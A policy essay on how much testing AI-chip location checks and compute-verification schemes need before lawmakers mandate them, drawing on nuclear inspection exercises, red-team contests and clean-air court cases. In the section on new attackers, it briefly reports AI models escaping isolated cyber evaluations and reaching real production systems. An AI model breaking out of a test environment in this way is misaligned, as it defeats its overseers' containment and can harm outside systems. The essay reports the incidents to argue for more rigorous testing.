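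The project is due to last 18 months, and no results seem to have appeared yet. Lucid stands to benefit if governments adopt verification technology, and its announcement gives neither the institute's name nor the red team's budget. But Lucid acknowledges that sixteen GPUs "is not a frontier cluster", that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the pilot can't cover hardware the owner hasn't declared.

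Lucid also writes that an architecture that survives the attacks will be ready to become a reference design and be scaled up. That is a sensible next step for engineers, but lawmakers should not take "ready" to mean ready for a mandate.

### Playing inspector and host

Nuclear arms control has a longer history of staged inspections. In 2007 Britain and Norway began the UK–Norway Initiative to study how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could verify that another country had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one.

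In June 2009 Norway and the United Kingdom swapped roles. Norwegian experts played Torland, an imaginary nuclear state that had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania. A radioactive cobalt source took the place of plutonium. To check a sealed container, the inspectors used a radiation detector with an information barrier, which turned the measurement into a green or red light and deleted everything else.

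The light correctly showed green all four times, and the inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the declared weapon through the process. But *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) also lists many weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts supplied the equipment, and nobody checked during the exercise that it was genuine.

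The participants also identified several points at which Torland could have diverted material or faked a reading. Torland was cooperative, and nobody reported that it had tried. The teams' high confidence therefore reflected how well they had worked together at least as much as how hard it would have been to cheat. Both teams said they wanted some way of measuring confidence, and *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) listed confidence in verification as a separate research area.

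None of the measurements could show that the object was a real weapon to begin with, which the two countries called the initialization problem. Evaluating a model in an enclave has much the same problem, because the host could submit the wrong model.

In December 2010 Britain took over the role of Torland, the host country, at a site belonging to its Atomic Weapons Establishment, and Norway sent the inspectors. The planners reused the earlier documents, but to make the hosts less helpful this time, they told them to put security first, act as if they had little experience of inspections, and respond to requests instead of volunteering help.

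The hosts refused to provide maps, banned GPS, supplied and operated all the equipment, and limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes. The inspectors thought "the facility" meant the room with the container, while the hosts meant the whole building, so changing into protective clothing used up much of the inspectors' time. Both sides also lost sight of the seals at points between choosing and applying them.

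The inspectors met their formal objectives but couldn't work out how Torland might smuggle material out, and the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) describes their confidence as low. The planners had accepted this possibility beforehand. They would count the exercise as a success if it fully explored the effects of the host's security, so they had no reason to hide a disappointing inspection.

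The comparison with 2009 doesn't isolate the effect of the host's manner, because the site and the inspectors' tasks also changed. It is still a direct reason for caution about pilots between friendly partners. The Gemini evaluation, like the 2009 exercise, had a helpful host and satisfied inspectors, and nobody has reported a version of it with an unhelpful host.

The 2010 hosts were obstructive, but they were assigned to show that they were complying, and they had reasons for secrecy that an honest state would share. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that in AI agreements, too, each added measure of assurance may expose valuable information. An inspector who is denied access can't easily tell whether the host is protecting a secret or hiding a violation, so a useful pilot would include hosts of both kinds.

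Other countries have continued these exercises. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers 15 years of work with Britain, including exercises in giving inspectors controlled access. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a partnership of 25 countries that held a hands-on dismantlement exercise in 2019 and later repeated it.

### Paying people to cheat

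A contest could add the incentive that the nuclear exercises lacked. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed one for AI verification. Each team would run real AI work on its own cluster of less than one megawatt and make mock agreements with the other teams about how the cluster is used. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for ways around the checks in a pilot data centre.

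The prize for undetected cheating is the best part of the proposal, because the winner would have to explain a method that the verifiers had missed. But the organisers may struggle to find independent attackers. IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Many of the contestants would know one another's methods, and a team that shares a builder's assumptions is likely to miss the flaws the builder missed. Outsiders can't easily practise, since one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

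Companies have recruited a wider range of attackers by offering rewards. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Apple promises that even its own staff can't read them. In October 2024 Apple released a virtual version of the system that researchers could run on a Mac, published the source code for some components, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious kind of attack.

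Such an offer gives strangers a reason to look for flaws, and opening the software saves them months of guesswork. But the researchers get a virtual copy while the servers stay in Apple's buildings, so the scheme mostly tests protection against outsiders, not against Apple itself. A reward programme also pays only for successes, so if nobody claims the top reward, the public can't tell how many people tried.

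A contest gives more information if it counts attempts. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs AI security contests, reported on a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to carry out harmful actions, and 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29. The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per success. Attacking a chip takes much longer than writing a prompt, so successful hardware attacks should cost more. But a verification contest could publish the same figures, and the number of failed attempts would also be evidence.

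### Old results and new attackers

If attackers fail to break a pilot, that result also becomes weaker evidence over time, because attackers acquire better tools. NIST recommends red-teaming contests for AI systems partly because real attackers keep adapting to particular defences.

AI models are now among those tools. According to Transformer, the UK institute reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Models have since broken into real systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated evaluation through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

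In the earlier example, testers with a 50% chance of finding any flaw found none, and the prototype then had a 67% chance of being secure. If new tools raise attackers' chance of finding a flaw to 90%, and these attackers find everything the old testers would have found, there is a 27% chance that they will break the prototype, even though its code has not changed.

IFP estimates that AI cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. At that rate, they would increase about twelvefold during Lucid's 18 months. If capability is measured by the length of attack a model can complete, as it often is in such estimates, models that could complete a two-day attack at the start could complete a 24-day attack by the end. An attack that fails in the first month should therefore be tried again in the last. IFP also estimates that Chinese and openly available models lag the leading ones by about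 eight months, so restricting access to the best models would delay attackers only briefly.

Age probably matters less for physical attacks. A model can help design a device or write the software that interprets its readings, but a person still has to open the server and attach it. Mechanisms that rely on remote servers and complicated firmware are more exposed. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium showed that an intruder on a data centre's network could alter a running model's weights in less than a minute if certain protections were switched off. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* notes that AI agents can help with the know-how for such an attack. The intruder could get in through a data-processing chip or the small computer used to manage the server remotely. Lucid's design also depends on a programmable network card and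 a control module inside the server, so its red team should probably try similar routes.

The same models make testing cheaper for builders. At $200 an hour, an expert's 20-hour attempt costs $4,000, and few projects would pay that after every software update. A model could repeat known attacks each time and leave the expert free to look for new ones.

Using AI to attack a pilot has two drawbacks. OpenAI allows the most sensitive cyber requests only from users it has vetted, so a small verification team may have weaker tools than a state that trains its own models. AI attackers can also reach systems outside the test. SC Media reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. An institute that runs live workloads on the servers under attack would need to guard against this before using AI agents.

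### What a citation should report

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (January 2026) asked industry what evidence or testing would build confidence in ways of protecting AI systems, and said the answers would shape pilots in a controlled environment. When a policy paper cites a prototype, eight facts would cover most of what a sceptical reader needs. The first is the version, because people can be wrong about what they tested. The SC Media column describes a test environment that was supposed to be isolated but could reach the public internet, and argues that every evaluation should record its version and configuration.

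The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that working prototypes "already exist on Nvidia H100 chips", and this claim is a good test of the list. The right-hand column shows what a reader can learn from the Fund, Transformer and IAPS together.

| What to report | Why it matters | The H100 location prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Updates and new attacks make old results less relevant | H100 chips, software version not given |
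| Sample | A small sample can miss common failures | Number of chips not given |
| Stand-ins | Each substitute needs a reason why it is harmless | Programs on Google's cloud served as landmarks |
| Adversary model | "Secure" means nothing without one | Not given for the test |
| Who attacked it | Builders miss flaws in their own work | No attack reported |
| Attackers' budget | It sets the price of the attacks that the test covers | None reported |
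| What failed | Errors show where the limits are | No failures or distance errors reported |
| What nobody tried | These are the next tests to run | No list given, but moving a chip in secret is an obvious one |

An accurate citation would be something like "Researchers have timed replies from H100 chips to servers in Google's cloud, but have not reported how many chips they used, how accurate the distances were, or any attempt to fool the system." This is less persuasive than the Fund's sentence and hard to fit in a short campaign document, but it would have let a congressional aide see immediately which questions to ask.

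The prototype's developers could presumably answer several of those questions in an afternoon, since they know which software they ran, how many chips they used and how large the distance errors were. Filling in the rows about attackers would require someone to fund an attack.

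## How much proof a legal mandate needs

The trade associations that oppose the Chip Security Act want location checks validated at global scale before Congress requires them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations also oppose the deployment that would produce the evidence.

The associations' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Congress should require a technology only if there is good reason to think it will work in use.
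2. A good reason means tests in real conditions, at global scale and against people who try to defeat it.
3. Nobody has tested location checks in this way.
4. So Congress should wait until somebody has.

The Fund argues in the other direction:

1. Tests at global scale require global deployment.
2. Chip companies won't deploy the checks without a law, because they profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up.
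3. So a Congress that waits for the tests will never act.
4. Meanwhile, smugglers take more chips to China every month.
5. So Congress should legislate now.

The Fund rejects the associations' second premise because it thinks the H100 prototypes and NVIDIA's own remarks are reason enough. The associations reject the Fund's first premise because they think the standards agency NIST could organise tests without a mandate. They also want Congress to increase funding for export enforcement before it tries new technology.

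NVIDIA is already making foreign neoclouds install Fleet Intelligence although no law requires it, which is a partial counterexample to the Fund's second premise. But Congress was close to passing such a law, so the threat of one may have been enough to make NVIDIA act.

The Catch-22 applies to some of the evidence the associations want. Measuring how many false alarms a million chips produce takes close to a million chips, so that evidence has to wait for deployment. But a red team can try a smuggler's tricks on two servers, as Lucid Computing plans to do, and a modest budget could pay for such tests now. Supporters can fairly cite the Catch-22 to explain the missing false-alarm data, but not the missing red-team tests.

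### What an error costs

How sure lawmakers need to be that a mechanism works depends on what they lose if they are wrong. Suppose a mechanism costs *c* whether or not it works, and provides a benefit worth *g* if it does. Lawmakers should adopt it if the probability that it works, *p*, is greater than *c*/*g*.

By the estimates Avellar and Grunewald use, location checks would cost at most $13.5 million in the first year. If working checks kept 1% of a $5 billion smuggling trade from reaching China, *g* would be $50 million and the threshold would be 27%. If they stopped 10%, the threshold would be under 3%. The price of the chips is a crude measure of what the United States gains by keeping them out of China. This calculation also leaves out sales that exporters might lose and any security flaws the new software might introduce. Even so, fairly weak evidence can be enough to justify trying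 a cheap measure.

Avellar and Grunewald consider a mechanism useful if it makes evading export controls more expensive, even if some people can still get around it.

An agreement between states to limit AI training is different, because each state would slow its own work in reliance on the checks. If the checks fail, the honest state falls behind a rival that cheated. Let *G* be the gain from an agreement that works and *L* the loss from being cheated. Relying on the checks makes sense only if *p*, the probability that they work, is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). That threshold is 50% if the loss equals the gain and 90% if the loss is nine times the gain.

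The checks wouldn't have to catch every violation, since a state that expects a good chance of being caught may decide not to cheat. But a state that complies needs evidence about what a rival government could do to get around them, and tests against smugglers provide little of that.

| | Raising the price of smuggling | Limiting AI training by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cheats | Resellers and brokers, some of them well funded | A government with its own laboratories |
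| What a pass has to mean | This chip is probably not in China | The state is keeping to the limit everywhere |
| Cost of missing one case | Some chips reach China | The honest state may lose its lead |
| If a chip doesn't answer | An inspector has a lead to follow | The state may refuse entry to inspectors |
| What else could catch a cheat | Customer checks, inspections, prosecutions | Intelligence services, and inspectors if the state admits them |
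| What the H100 location prototype supports | A trial with real exporters, with inspections as a backstop | Part of a register of declared chips, and nothing about what they compute |

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export controls would let governments test mechanisms that might later support AI agreements. Governments could plausibly learn about false alarms, registers and inspection routines this way. As a caution, Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency then began to weigh everything it knew about a state's nuclear capabilities.

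### Cars that nobody had driven 50,000 miles

American judges have had to decide what a few prototypes prove about mass production, most clearly in disputes over air pollution. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90% cut in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars by the 1975 model year. Because the law was meant to force manufacturers to develop new technology, it also let them apply for a one-year delay if they could show that effective controls were not available. Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester applied in 1972. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused, and the companies challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

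Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, wrote the court's opinion. The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles, of which only one had met the new limits. Nobody had driven any of them 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to stay within the limits. The EPA therefore forecast each maker's results with a formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

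A Chrysler test car emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, after an adjustment for lead in the fuel. To forecast its emissions at higher mileage, the EPA multiplied this figure by 0.67, which gave 0.18 grams, well under the limit of 0.41. The car would still pass with any factor up to about 1.5. But the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used a factor of 2.5 in its own work. With that factor, the car would emit 0.68 grams and clearly fail. The forecast therefore depended mostly on a factor that nobody had measured over the full distance.

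The EPA's factors for Ford were also below 1, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age. The agency assumed owners would replace the catalyst once, though the manufacturers had not done this in their tests. General Motors had hardly tested the type of catalyst the EPA thought best, so the EPA took the emissions of a GM car without a catalyst and estimated the effect of adding one, mainly from tests of Fords.

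The EPA raised its forecasts to allow for "prototype-to-production slippage", the possibility that factory cars would do worse than the test cars. Advocates of chip tracking have made no comparable allowance for location checks, because nobody has estimated how much worse the checks would do on ordinary customers' chips than in the demonstration.

The judges rejected the manufacturers' argument that only existing technology could count as available. The EPA could take into account improvements that engineers could make during the two years before production, but it had to show that its method of prediction was reliable. The judges were not convinced, because the whole forecast rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. Judge Leventhal imagined the EPA replying that a single working light bulb is enough to prove the principle, and answered that "we do not yet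 have one that has worked". The H100 location prototype is stronger evidence on this point because it worked at least once.

The judges also weighed the risk of wrongly refusing a delay against the risk of wrongly granting one. An EPA official had argued that the agency could correct a wrong refusal by relaxing the limits later but couldn't undo a wrong delay. The judges thought relaxing the limits later could hurt a company that had already prepared for them. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and if it prepared for the strict limits and the EPA then loosened them for everyone, Ford would be left with cars that performed worse than its rivals'. Chip makers could face the same problem if one of them built a costly location system and Commerce then accepted a signed declaration from the others.

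The other half of the judges' reasoning applies less well to AI chips. The Academy expected a one-year delay to have little effect on total pollution. A delay with AI chips may do more harm, because the government can't easily get back chips that have reached China.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought judges lacked the knowledge to assess deterioration factors. He wanted the EPA to open its methods to questioning before it decided, so that scientists and the public could test them. This approach would suit the H100 prototype, whose distance errors remain unpublished.

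The court sent the case back to the EPA, which granted the delay in April 1973 and set interim limits, stricter in California than elsewhere. Most 1975 cars had catalytic converters anyway. The hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams per mile took effect nationally in 1980, and the carbon monoxide limit a year later. The technology worked, as the EPA had believed, but this doesn't show that its 1972 calculations were right, because no carmaker had to meet the original limits on the original date.

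### "Adequately demonstrated"

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base emission limits for new factories and power plants on the best system that has been "adequately demonstrated". Cement makers challenged the limits for their industry. One of the grounds Leventhal lists is that nobody had adequately demonstrated that plants could meet the limits. According to a summary of *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the limits back because the EPA had disclosed its test results and methods too late for comment and had answered technical criticisms poorly.

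The judges accepted that the EPA could project from existing technology, within reason, and did not require every existing plant to meet the limits already. In *Essex Chem. Corp. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit distinguished the requirement that the system be adequately demonstrated from the requirement that the standard be achievable. In the readiness argument, demonstrating the system belongs to premise 1, while achievability is closer to premise 3, which extends the result to every plant the rule covers.

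The D.C. Circuit upheld the limits in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975), after the EPA had reconsidered them. The filters and dust collectors in dispute became ordinary equipment. Cement plant builders already knew them well, so the gap between demonstration and general use was small.

The phrase "adequately demonstrated" was harder to apply to carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from a power plant's exhaust. In 2015 the EPA set a limit for new coal plants that assumed they would capture part of their carbon dioxide. The agency relied heavily on Boundary Dam in Canada, where a single generating unit had begun capturing carbon a year earlier. Opponents replied that one subsidised unit could not demonstrate a system for an industry. Congress had already addressed part of this objection in a 2005 energy law, which says that a technology isn't adequately demonstrated solely because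 a plant receiving aid under that law uses it.

In 2024 the EPA went further and called for 90% capture by 2032 at coal plants that would stay open beyond 2038. Challengers said that no commercial power plant had sustained that rate for long. In June 2025, before any court had decided the point, the EPA proposed to repeal the rule, partly because it no longer considered 90% capture adequately demonstrated. There was a new administration by then, but little new evidence from Boundary Dam. Only a handful of power plants worldwide capture carbon at scale.

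Judges have also accepted a forecast about unfinished technology. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1981), the majority upheld a limit on soot from diesel cars that depended on a filter still in development. It asked whether the EPA had answered objections, identified the main steps left, and given plausible reasons for thinking engineers could complete them in time. One judge dissented because he thought the record didn't support the prediction. The EPA later delayed the limit from 1985 to 1987, which suggests he had reason to doubt the date.

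In clean-air litigation, judges let the EPA count improvements that engineers would make before the deadline, but the chip bill's "feasible and appropriate" clause may not allow this. A manufacturer could then argue that a check still needing a year of work when the bill is enacted is not a feasible technique.

A judge might also never examine such a claim, because the main export control law exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary court review. If Commerce accepted a weak demonstration, it would probably be up to Congress to notice.

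### Between a study and a mandate

Lawmakers don't have to choose between waiting for perfect evidence and requiring every chip to answer pings at once.

The trade associations favour a study led by NIST. Its main drawback is delay. If smugglers move 140,000 chips a year and a location check would stop one in ten, a two-year study would let through 28,000 chips that the check could have stopped. The Fund therefore calls a study unnecessary delay. A study of documents would add little to what is already known, so the study's budget should go on chips, servers and people paid to attack them.

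NVIDIA preferred voluntary use until November 2026. Honest customers who volunteer can reveal how often the software raises false alarms, without any new law, but smugglers don't volunteer. NVIDIA's new requirement for foreign neoclouds partly addresses this, but TechRadar notes that the company will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, which suggests it doesn't expect the software to be enough.

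A narrower mandate would cover only the riskiest exports. The Commerce Department already sorts destinations by risk. In November 2026 it said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting their programme of random chip returns in the same three countries. They would also reserve on-site inspections, which are effective but expensive, mainly for high-risk exports. Smugglers can avoid a regional mandate by moving to a country it doesn't cover, and the governments singled out may resent it.

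The US House's July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act would introduce duties in stages. After the first requirement, Commerce could add stronger ones, possibly with faster licensing for chips that meet them. Commerce would review new mechanisms within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years. These reviews are a good idea, but they would assess whether something newer should replace the existing mechanisms, not how many diverted chips those mechanisms have missed. Staging also means that companies may pay for a system that Commerce soon replaces. Rehman objects that the deadlines are far too long, though she notes that they are maximums and that Commerce could move faster.

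The bill also allows several methods of compliance, an approach the Fund supports. Eastland describes the version in the defence package as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. This flexibility protects exporters if pings work badly. But if Commerce lets each company choose, many will pick the easiest method, and any method that nobody picks will produce no evidence of whether it works.

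Some of these options work better together. Commerce could immediately require inspections in the riskiest countries and require connected chips there to answer pings. At first, a failed ping would only be a reason to inspect. Meanwhile, NIST could pay outsiders to attack the system, and Commerce could set a date for deciding whether to extend the pings to the whole fleet.

As with attestation, inspectors would still have to visit some of the sites that passed, chosen at random. If they found no chips missing at 300 such sites, the true share of passing sites with missing chips would probably be below 1%, provided that the inspectors weren't fooled. Avellar and Grunewald propose that Commerce accredit private auditors to spare its staff, though no accreditation system exists yet.

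The clean-air judges expected the party that held the information to produce it. NVIDIA has the records from more than 100,000 monitored chips, so Congress could require it to report how many failed a location check and how many of those were false alarms. Congress could also set the acceptable rate of missed diversions before the trial begins, much as it did in 1970 when it required a 90% cut in car emissions.
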